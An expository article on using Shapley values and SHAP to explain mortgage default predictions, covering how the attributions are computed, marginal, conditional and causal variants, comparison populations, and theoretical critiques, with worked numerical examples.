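# Explaining Mortgage Default Predictions with Shapley Values: Methods, Evidence and the Cost of Wrong Explanations

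## Default models, lending decisions and Shapley values

A default model is a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. Mortgage lenders use default models to decide on applications and set interest rates. Loan servicers, the companies that collect payments on existing mortgages, use them to identify borrowers who may soon fall behind. The more accurate models are often too complicated to read directly, so lenders add an explanation that divides one borrower's prediction among the model's inputs, such as loan size and recent overdrafts. Many of these explanations rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Because the explanation is calculated separately from the prediction, it can be wrong even when the prediction is right. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* contrasts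 this risk with the case of a simple model, where an error can be traced to a specific line.

### What a default model takes in and puts out

Modelers call the inputs features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) lists typical ones from the public loan records of Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders: the borrower's credit score (300 to 850), the unpaid balance, the original and current interest rates, the number of borrowers, the number of days a payment is late, and the combined loan-to-value ratio, which is all the mortgage debt on a property divided by its appraised value. A bank that also holds the borrower's current account can add features such as the average savings balance or the number of recent overdrafts.

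A default model estimates the probability, such as 12%, that a loan will default within a stated period. This requires a definition of default. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) uses a common one, the first time a loan is 90 days or more past due. Its sample contains 91,563 Freddie Mac loans made in 2007 and 2008 and followed until the end of 2020. Over the whole period, 6,640 of them defaulted, or about 7%, but defaults occurred in only 0.16% of the 4.15 million months in which a loan could have defaulted. A probability of default is therefore hard to interpret unless its period is stated.

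The traditional default model in consumer lending is the points scorecard. Its designer sorts each feature into bands and gives each band a fixed number of points, and the applicant's score is the total. Underneath lies a logistic regression, which adds up the features on the scale of log-odds. The odds of default are the probability $p$ divided by $1-p$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

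$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_Mx_M$$

Here each $x$ is a feature and each $\beta$ is the weight the regression learned for it. The points are the terms of this sum, rescaled for convenience, and the lender sets the scale by choosing how many points double the odds. A scorecard needs no separate explanation because the lender can show a refused applicant exactly which bands lowered the score, and by how many points.

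Conventional scorecards are clear because their structure is rigid. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of an applicant who has used 85% of the credit available on cards and similar accounts. A scorecard assigns that figure the same value in a fifteen-year credit file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent ones, although most loan officers would weigh it differently in the two cases.

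Boosted trees can distinguish between these two applicants. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and a single tree is easy to read. A small tree that Islam and colleagues fitted to the Freddie Mac data predicts no default whenever the credit score is above 748. At or below 748, it predicts default if the borrower is behind on payments. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, which recurs in this literature, is a popular program for gradient boosting. One feature may appear in dozens of the trees with a different threshold each time, and its effect on the prediction depends on the answers to the other questions.

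The result appears in a model of default on 6 million UK mortgages that Jung and Bracke (2019) described on the Bank of England's staff blog. They plotted each borrower's interest rate against its influence on the predicted risk. The points lay on a straight line for a simple linear model, but for the machine-learning model they formed a band that rose and fell, with different influences for borrowers at similar rates. Across the whole portfolio, the two models had much the same main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate. Explaining the prediction for one borrower therefore seems harder than identifying what matters for borrowers in general.

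### Accuracy, cut-offs and decisions

Analysts usually judge a default model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Accuracy would mislead because defaults are rare, so a model predicting that nobody defaults would be correct for about 93% of the Freddie Mac loans above. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study of bond defaults, omits accuracy for this reason. But AUC measures only how the model ranks borrowers. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a lender who priced loans on the halved figures would lose money.

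The advantage of boosted trees over logistic regression varies considerably between studies. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.94 for XGBoost and 0.77 for logistic regression. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports 0.894 for XGBoost and 0.890 for logistic regression. It also reports 0.900 for a logistic regression that takes in each borrower's daily credit behavior as a curve, which is not significantly different from the XGBoost result. The chapter on explainable credit scoring advises lenders to keep the readable model wherever the loss in AUC is small, which it says is the case for many consumer portfolios. Where the loss is larger, the lender has a reason to use the complicated model, whose predictions then need explaining.

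Lenders use a cut-off to turn the probability of default into a decision. In the usual setup described in *SHAP in Practice*, a companion chapter, the model returns a probability and a separate decision engine compares it with the cut-off. If the cut-off is 10%, the lender refuses an applicant at 12% and accepts one at 9%. Servicers rank customers by risk instead. Flagstar, a US mortgage company, described its "early indicator risk model" in *up in the air*, a 2019 article in the trade publication DS News. A customer who normally pays a day early but has not paid by the fifth of the month counts as a higher risk than one who always pays on the fifth, and Flagstar calls riskier customers earlier or more often.

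The refusal and the place in the calling queue depend on the score alone, so a wrong explanation would not change either. The explanation matters when somebody has to give a reason for the decision or choose what to do next.

### Who wants an explanation

*Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, an article from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, says that refused applicants want to know which main factors raised their estimated risk and what they would need to change to get approved next time. US law gives applicants a right to the main reasons. An underwriter, the lender's employee who reviews the application, wants an explanation they can check. Sudjianto and Burakov say that an explanation for a credit analyst should connect the poor score to identifiable parts of the record, such as recent payment problems or heavy use of available credit. If the missed payment behind a refusal was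 a clerical error, the underwriter can then correct it.

Loan servicers already know from the default score which borrowers to call. ICE's *Mortgage Scores*, a vendor's product sheet, describes default probabilities that appear on the servicer's screen for each loan and help staff to prioritize. Deciding what to offer the borrower is harder. Freddie Mac's *Our Servicing Vision* lists payment deferrals and changes to the loan's terms among the options. A servicer can't tell from a 12% default probability which option fits, and might use the explanation of the prediction to help decide.

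*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output, from global explanations, which describe the model's general behavior. Customers mostly want a local explanation. Developers mostly want a global one, as do model validators, who test a lender's models independently of the people who built them, and regulators, including the public supervisors that oversee banks. The same method often supplies both. Jung and Bracke built their global explanation by averaging thousands of individual ones, which would not remove an error that runs in the same direction for many borrowers.

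In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue that a single disclosure for all these readers is likely to overload consumers and still not give supervisors a reliable picture of the model.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains of a group of players who cooperate. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The method needs to know what the model would predict with only some of the features in hand, and the rule that supplies those figures is the contribution function, written $v(S)$ for a set of features $S$. Suppose that it gives these values for a borrower with a high loan-to-value ratio and recent overdrafts:

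| Known about the borrower | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the average borrower) | 3% |
| High loan-to-value ratio only | 5% |
| Recent overdrafts only | 6% |
| Both | 12% |

The explanation has to account for the difference of 9 percentage points between 3% and 12%. The ratio adds 2 points if it comes first (from 3% to 5%) and 6 if it comes after the overdrafts (from 6% to 12%), so its Shapley value is the average, 4 points. The overdrafts add 3 points if they come first and 7 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 5 points, and the two values sum to 9.

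The loan-to-value ratio and the overdrafts add only 2 and 3 points separately, and the other 4 points come from their combination. The Shapley value splits those 4 points equally between the two features. The 4 points attributed to the loan-to-value ratio therefore include 2 that are there only because this borrower also has overdrafts, which the attribution does not show.

With $M$ features in all, making up the set $N$, the attribution to feature $j$ is

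$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that excludes $j$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in the prediction when $j$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. With two features, both fractions are one half. With three, the empty set and the set of both other features each have a weight of one third, and the two single-feature sets each have a weight of one sixth.

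This rule has four attractive properties, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) set out for predictions in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*. *Efficiency* means that the attributions sum to the whole gap between the borrower's prediction and the average prediction. *Symmetry* means that two features receive equal attributions if they add the same amount to every set of the other features. A *dummy player*, a feature that adds nothing to any set, receives zero. *Linearity* means that if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two, which is very useful for models made of many trees. Shapley, and later Young (1985), proved that no other way of dividing the payoff has all four properties.

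That proof takes the contribution function as given. The four properties don't determine how to calculate the 5% and the 6% in the table. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that choosing how to do so is often the most consequential choice in the method. Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ in this choice because they fill in the unknown features differently.

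The 3% starting point is a choice too, because it depends on the comparison population. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and had drawn 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When they used the same model to compare the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and had drawn 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most.

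A little evidence suggests that people find the division natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online participants a small tree in which fever and cough together raised a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was 30 each, which is the Shapley division. This was an easy test because the tree treated the two symptoms alike, so symmetry and efficiency were enough to give the answer. A case like the 4 and 5 points above would have been a stronger test.

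### From four feature sets to billions

Each new feature doubles the number of sets, because it can be in or out of every existing set. Two features give 4 sets, ten give 1,024, twenty give about a million and thirty give more than a billion. The exact calculation requires $v(S)$ for every set, and each $v(S)$ is itself an average over many model runs. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for the exact calculation at about ten features, and many default models have more.

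Early applications to statistics added to the computation by retraining the model on every set of features. In papers from 2010 and 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko instead kept the one trained model, replaced missing features with values drawn from the training data, and sampled orders of the features rather than going through all of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and that only Shapley values satisfied a short list of desirable properties within it. They named their version SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", and introduced Kernel SHAP, an algorithm that needs fewer model runs than the earlier sampling to reach similar accuracy.

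Kernel SHAP calculates Shapley values by regression. It fits one number per feature so that, for any set of features $S$, the starting value plus the numbers for that set is as close as possible to $v(S)$. The table above is small enough to work through by hand. The fit must reproduce the 3% and the 12% exactly, so the two attributions must sum to 9 points. They should also be close to the 2 points that the ratio adds alone and the 3 that the overdrafts add alone. Those sum to only 5, so least squares splits the missing 4 points evenly, which again gives 4 for the ratio and 5 for the overdrafts.

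With more features the sets need unequal weights for the regression to return Shapley values. A set of size $|S|$ gets the weight

$$k(M,|S|)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With ten features, a set of one feature gets seventy times the weight of a set of five. Most sets hardly affect the result, so Kernel SHAP can fit the regression to a sample that favors the sets with the largest weights. The chapter on explainable credit scoring suggests about 2,000 samples for 25 features, out of 33 million possible sets, and at least 10,000 for 100 features. The method works for any model, but its attributions are estimates, so a second run with different samples will give slightly different ones.

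TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published the next year, works only for trees and uses their structure. At a split on a known feature, it follows the borrower's branch. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every set of features would be no faster, so TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. Because Shapley values are linear, the attributions for a thousand trees are the sums of the attributions for each tree.

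For $M$ features and $T$ trees of depth $D$ with at most $L$ leaves each, TreeSHAP reduces the number of steps from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. With 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10, each with up to 1,024 leaves, the direct method would need roughly 10³⁶ steps and TreeSHAP about 100 million. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction from a model of that size in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) has since reduced the $D^2$ to $D$. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, but its speed doesn't show that weighting the branches in this way is the right way to treat an unknown feature.

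Mortgage default was an early application. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, the study behind Jung and Bracke's post, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) estimated Shapley values with Quantitative Input Influence, a sampling method close to that of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They found that the loan-to-value ratio and the current interest rate were among the key drivers of predicted default, and that explanations differed considerably between groups of loans.

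### Percentage points and log-odds

The worked example was in percentage points, but much software reports attributions in log-odds. Boosted trees for default usually add up in log-odds, and the program converts the total into a probability only at the end, so TreeSHAP's sums apply most directly to the log-odds. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) also recommends explaining the log-odds, because probabilities do not in general add, whereas models such as logistic regression treat log-odds as additive. For the borrower above, much of the apparent interaction between the loan-to-value ratio and the overdrafts came from the scale. The ratio adds 2 percentage points before the overdrafts and 6 after them. When the four percentages in the table are converted to log-odds, it adds 0.53 before and 0.76 after.

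The drawback is that a log-odds attribution doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a rise in probability from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log-odds. The same 0.81 takes a borrower from 1% to 2.2%, or from 50% to 69%. To tell a borrower how many percentage points overdrafts added, a lender has to specify a starting probability, but the Shapley value is an average over many starting probabilities.

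An explanation in log-odds also does not start from the average probability of default, even after its starting point is converted to a probability. If half of a group have log-odds of 0 and half have 4, the average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. But the two halves have probabilities of 50% and 98%, which average 74%.

Measuring attributions in log-odds or in probability can change which feature ranks first. In SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, part of the software's documentation, a toy model adds 1 to the log-odds under a common condition and 100 under a rare one. For a case that meets neither condition, the rare one ranks first in log-odds, with an attribution of −6.0 against −0.5. The common one ranks first in probability, at −0.11 against −0.03, because probability cannot exceed 100% however high the log-odds. The example is extreme, but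 *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found a different order of important features after rescaling TreeSHAP's log-odds attributions to probabilities.

The choice between probability and log-odds does not affect the lending decision. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that a cut-off on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other. Refusing everyone whose predicted probability of default is above 10% is the same as refusing everyone whose log-odds are above about −2.2. The same applicants are refused either way, but the factor at the top of a refused applicant's list may depend on which scale the lender's software uses.

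## What a Shapley value measures when features are correlated

A default model needs a value for every input. To get a prediction for a borrower with a high loan-to-value ratio and an unknown overdraft record, the analyst has to fill in the overdrafts. The analyst can take them from randomly chosen borrowers or from borrowers who also have a high loan-to-value ratio, who may have more overdrafts than most. This choice can change a borrower's Shapley values, and even reverse their sign, without any change to the model.

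### Two contribution functions

Drawing the unknown features from everybody gives marginal Shapley values. Drawing them from people who match the borrower on the known features gives conditional Shapley values. The two contribution functions are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ denotes the borrower's values of the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ denotes the unknown features, which vary from person to person. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the comparison population, and the condition $X_S=x_S$ restricts it to people who share the borrower's known values. Without the condition, the calculation leaves out correlations between known and unknown features but keeps those among the unknown features.

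Both functions start from the average prediction and end at the borrower's own prediction, so their attributions have the same total. If the features are independent, the two functions are identical, because knowing one feature gives no information about the others.

It is hard to tell which version a lender is using. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, but Kernel SHAP returns marginal values because it fills in unknown features from the training data without regard to the known ones. Aas and colleagues describe this as an assumption of independence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) classes the original TreeSHAP as conditional, although it can't credit a feature that is absent from the trees. In a test in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and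 colleagues, 2020), TreeSHAP's results were close to the marginal ones. Recent releases default to a marginal version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

If two features together follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and are standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then when one has the value $x$, the other is on average $\rho x$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. Let $x_1$ be the share of card credit a borrower has used and $x_2$ the average overdraft, with a correlation of 0.8. The model ignores overdrafts, and its output, in log-odds relative to the average, is $f=x_1$. The borrower is two standard deviations above average on both features.

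| Known about the borrower | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Card use only | 2 | 2 |
| Overdraft only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ in one row. Someone who knows only that the overdraft is high should expect card use to be high too, at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The marginal calculation keeps card use at its average of 0.

The marginal Shapley values are therefore 2 for card use and 0 for the overdraft. In the conditional calculation, card use adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, which averages 1.2. The overdraft adds 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.8. The conditional explanation thus assigns 40% of this borrower's excess risk to the overdraft, which the model does not use.

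### A feature whose attribution changes sign

Now let $x_1$ be the loan size and $x_2$ the borrower's income, with a correlation of 0.9. The model is $f=x_1-0.5x_2$, so a larger loan raises the predicted risk and a higher income lowers it. The borrower is one standard deviation above average on both, which gives an output of 0.5.

In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the borrower's difference from the average on that feature. This gives loan size a value of 1 and income a value of −0.5.

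For the conditional values, if only the loan size is known, the expected income is 0.9 and the expected output is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If only the income is known, the expected loan size is 0.9 and the expected output is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The loan size adds 0.55 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.325. The income adds 0.4 if it comes first and −0.05 if it comes second, so its value is 0.175.

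The two explanations give the borrower's high income opposite signs, so it reduces the predicted risk in one and increases it in the other. The conditional result is positive because people with high incomes tend to take large loans, which in this example raise the predicted risk by more than the high incomes lower it.

For any linear model of two such features, $f=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, the conditional method moves the amount

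$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1)$$

from the first feature's marginal value to the second's. In the income example this is 0.675. The sign changes only when the correlation is above two-thirds. At a correlation of 0.5, the income would receive −0.125, which is smaller than the marginal figure but on the same side of zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, derive the general version for any number of Gaussian features.

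Attribution can also move in only one direction. *RelShap* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which one feature is calculated from another, just as a flag for loans above 80% of a property's value is calculated from the loan-to-value ratio. Because the ratio determines the flag but cannot be recovered from it, half of the flag's marginal attribution moves to the ratio, and none of the ratio's moves to the flag.

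### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the real borrower's features from the numbers that reach the model, and argue that an explanation of the model concerns the numbers. Observing that a borrower has a large overdraft makes heavy card use more likely, but typing a large overdraft into the lender's software changes nothing else in the record. When an analyst sets some inputs by hand, the others therefore keep their usual distribution, and averaging the model's output over that distribution gives the marginal contribution function. The analyst does not need to know how income and loan size affect each other in the world, because the only causal link that matters runs from the inputs to the output.

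Their main objection is that conditional values give credit to features the model does not use. In their example, the output equals one yes-or-no feature, and a second feature always has the same value as the first. The second feature receives an attribution of a quarter, positive or negative, although changing it would never change the output. The dummy-player property does not rule this out, because it guarantees zero credit only for features that add nothing to the contribution function, and the second feature does add information there.

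Chen and colleagues tested the two methods on loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. They fitted a logistic regression for default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal value is the change in log-odds from setting one feature to its average. Janzing and colleagues also tested the methods on linear models and took the marginal formula as the correct answer. Both experiments illustrate what marginal values measure, but they can't show that a lender should measure it.

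Marginal values have practical advantages too. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that they are much simpler to estimate and that they reveal which of two correlated features a model depends on, which helps developers find bugs. They also suit a legal requirement that the reasons for a refusal name factors the lender actually scored.

### The case for conditional values

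The marginal method evaluates the model on records that no real borrower could have. Suppose that a default model uses monthly debt payments, income and the ratio of the two. Replacing the ratio with that of a random borrower produces a record whose ratio does not match its debt and income. The training data contains no such records, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, and the explanation includes that output. Even when no exact formula links the features, substituting values can produce records far from any real borrower. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots this for two correlated features, and some of the substituted points lie well outside the training data.

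Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden yes-or-no state. In 1% of the records, the first five features showed the opposite state. They then trained a model to detect these outliers. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal method created outliers of its own by mixing values from different records. The task favors conditional values because the model was trained only to detect broken correlations, and a default model is trained for a different task. But the result shows that impossible records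 can change a ranking.

Their second experiment is closer to a lender's concerns. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution to sex fell to zero, but the conditional attributions were similar for both models. A lender could therefore pass an audit based on marginal values while using a model that treats men and women much as before. Conditional values would reveal that predictions still varied with sex, but not whether the model used sex itself or something correlated with it.

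Conditional values also depend less on how a model is built. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, written at the US lender Discover Financial Services, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) show that two models can fit the same data equally well but have very different marginal values. If the two models give identical predictions for every realistic borrower, their conditional values are identical. This matters to a lender that regularly retrains its model. Miroshnikov and colleagues still recommend the marginal method for explaining the model itself.

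Conditional values also have drawbacks. The analyst has to estimate how the unknown features are distributed for every set of known ones, which introduces error. The result also depends on which features count as separate players, as Kumar and colleagues show by adding an exact copy of a feature. In the earlier example, where predictions ran from 3% to 12%, the loan-to-value ratio received 4 percentage points and the overdrafts 5. If the lender's data contain the overdraft count twice under different names, the ratio receives 4.67 points and each copy 2.17. The ratio now ranks first and exceeds the two copies combined, although no prediction has changed.

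Chen and colleagues concluded that marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They supported the claim about conditional values with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had left out. Sarpong and Commey made a similar distinction in 2026, between marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts the outcome.

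Choosing the method to fit the question seems the right way to settle most of the dispute between marginal and conditional Shapley values. An underwriter who asks which entries in the file produced the score needs marginal values, while an auditor looking for a hidden proxy for sex needs conditional ones. Neither method was designed to tell a borrower what would happen if their income rose, because that question is about the world outside the model.

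### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, offer a third contribution function:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The notation $do(X_S=x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to the borrower's values and letting the consequences follow. Janzing and colleagues apply it only to the numbers entered into the model, whereas Heskes and colleagues apply it to the borrower's real circumstances, where a change in one feature can cause a change in another.

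In the income example, suppose that a higher income leads people to take larger loans but a larger loan does not raise anyone's income. Setting the income to 1 then raises the expected loan size to 0.9, while setting the loan size to 1 leaves the expected income at 0. The three methods give three different explanations:

| Method | Loan size | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.325 | 0.175 |
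| Causal | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The causal attribution to income has two parts. The direct effect is −0.5, because higher income lowers the model's predicted risk. The indirect effect is +0.45, because higher income leads to a larger loan, which raises the predicted risk. Marginal Shapley values include only direct effects.

An unused feature can receive causal credit only if it influences a feature that the model uses. In the overdraft example, the overdraft would receive 0.8 if overdrafts led people to use their cards, and 0 if card use led to overdrafts or if a lost job caused both.

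Causal Shapley values require knowing which features influence which. Heskes and colleagues built four causal models that imply the same distribution of features, so borrower data would not be enough to identify the correct one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* prefers marginal and conditional values for practical reasons like this.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, doubt that causal Shapley values go far enough. They imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else without checking their credit. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. SHAP attributes the rejection about equally to her gender and her credit, though the bank never looked at her credit. They say that causal Shapley values also conflict with the causal structure in some cases,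 and they propose a different measure that holds fixed the steps that did not occur but needs a full probabilistic model of the causes. Part of the problem is the input to any Shapley method. The bank approves only men with good credit, whichever check comes first, so an explanation calculated from that rule alone cannot reflect the order of the checks.

### The comparison population

The choice of comparison population can reorder the reasons even when the features are independent and the marginal and conditional methods agree. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant was one case. In a linear model the cause is easy to see, because the attribution to feature $j$ is

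$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of that feature in the comparison population. The weight and the applicant's value stay the same, but the average does not.

Consider an invented model that adds 0.04 to the log-odds of default for each percentage point of the loan-to-value ratio, 0.02 for each percentage point of card credit used and 0.5 for each missed payment. A refused applicant has a ratio of 90%, has used 70% of the available card credit and has missed two payments. Each cell shows the population's average and, after the semicolon, the applicant's attribution:

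| Comparison population | Loan-to-value ratio | Card credit used | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 70%; 0.80 | 45%; 0.50 | 0.8; 0.60 |
| Approved applicants | 68%; 0.88 | 30%; 0.80 | 0.1; 0.95 |
| Applicants near the cut-off | 85%; 0.20 | 50%; 0.40 | 1.5; 0.25 |

All three rows are correct, although the main reason for the high score is the loan-to-value ratio in the first, missed payments in the second and card use in the third.

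Kumar and colleagues say that this kind of explanation is contrastive, meaning that it explains why the model made one prediction rather than another. A comparison with all applicants explains why the applicant is riskier than average, but an average prediction may not correspond to any actual person. A comparison with approved applicants is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. A comparison with applicants near the cut-off shows what separates this applicant from a narrow approval, but features that marginal applicants share, such as a high loan-to-value ratio, almost disappear from the explanation.

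The choice of population also affects conditional values through correlations, which differ between populations. A lender that accepts high loan-to-value ratios only from people with clean records creates a negative correlation between the ratio and missed payments among its approved applicants. There may be no such correlation among all applicants.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

Kumar and colleagues see no good choice between marginal and conditional values, because each has serious faults. Chen and colleagues replied in the same year that each is meaningful for its own purpose. That answers Kumar and colleagues' objection about the contribution function, but not their two other objections, which apply even when the features are independent.

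If a model multiplies several independent features whose averages are zero, each feature receives an equal share of the output, even if one value is large and another small. An equal split is defensible because no factor in a product contributes anything without the others. But the attributions do not show that the features interact, as in the earlier example of the loan-to-value ratio and overdrafts.

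Shapley values can also mislead people who use them as advice. Suppose that a model scores people by $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is standardized and Gaussian and a higher score is better. The average score is 0. A person with $x=1$ has the highest possible score, 2, so any change in $x$ would lower it. Yet $x$ receives an attribution of 2, which the person could mistake for a reason to raise $x$ further.

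Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general result. It covers every method that is complete, which is another name for the efficiency property, and linear, which here means that in a model without interactions each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP is both. Somebody sees the attribution and has to say which of two things the model does near the borrower, for instance whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Call the share of correct answers in the worst rising case the sensitivity, and in the worst falling case the specificity. The theorem states that

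$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A person who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin could do as well.

The proof works by changing the model's predictions for people whose features are far from the borrower's. The attribution depends on the average prediction over the comparison population, so changing these predictions enough can give the attribution any chosen value, even if the predictions near the borrower stay the same. Two models with opposite slopes at the borrower can therefore have the same attribution.

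The theorem requires a continuous feature, some members of the comparison population outside the borrower's neighborhood, and a class of models flexible enough for this construction. Neural networks are flexible enough, unlike linear models. Boosted trees don't meet the formal assumption because their predictions change in steps, but the same construction seems to work with steps.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how ordinary models behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and found that SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data. One of the tests seems too harsh, though. In that test, a positive attribution was read to mean that increasing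 the feature would increase the output, and a negative one that it would not. Even in a linear model with a positive weight, this reading is wrong for every borrower whose feature value is below average, because the attribution is negative but increasing the feature would still increase the output. A reader who knew whether a borrower was above or below average would do better.

The theorem doesn't depend on that test. For lenders, it means that Shapley values can correctly divide the gap between a borrower's prediction and the average, yet give no guidance on what the borrower should change. Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input and running the model again. For ten features and a model of limited steepness, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time. That many runs is practical for a lender that owns the model, and testing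 a single planned change, such as paying off a card, takes only one.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began a separate line of criticism that uses logic to define which features are relevant. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which removing any fact would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

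A hypothetical lender refuses anyone who is in arrears or wants to borrow more than 95% of the property's value. Each condition applies to half of all applicants, independently of the other, so the lender refuses 75%. One refused applicant is in arrears but has a low loan-to-value ratio. The Shapley values are 37.5 percentage points for the arrears and −12.5 for the ratio, even though the arrears guarantee refusal whatever the ratio is.

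The −12.5 can sensibly be read to mean that the low ratio counted in the applicant's favor but could not outweigh the arrears. Other cases are harder to defend. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one and that a relevant feature can receive a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the misranking result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest attribution. These errors occur in exact Shapley values, so better estimation would not remove them.

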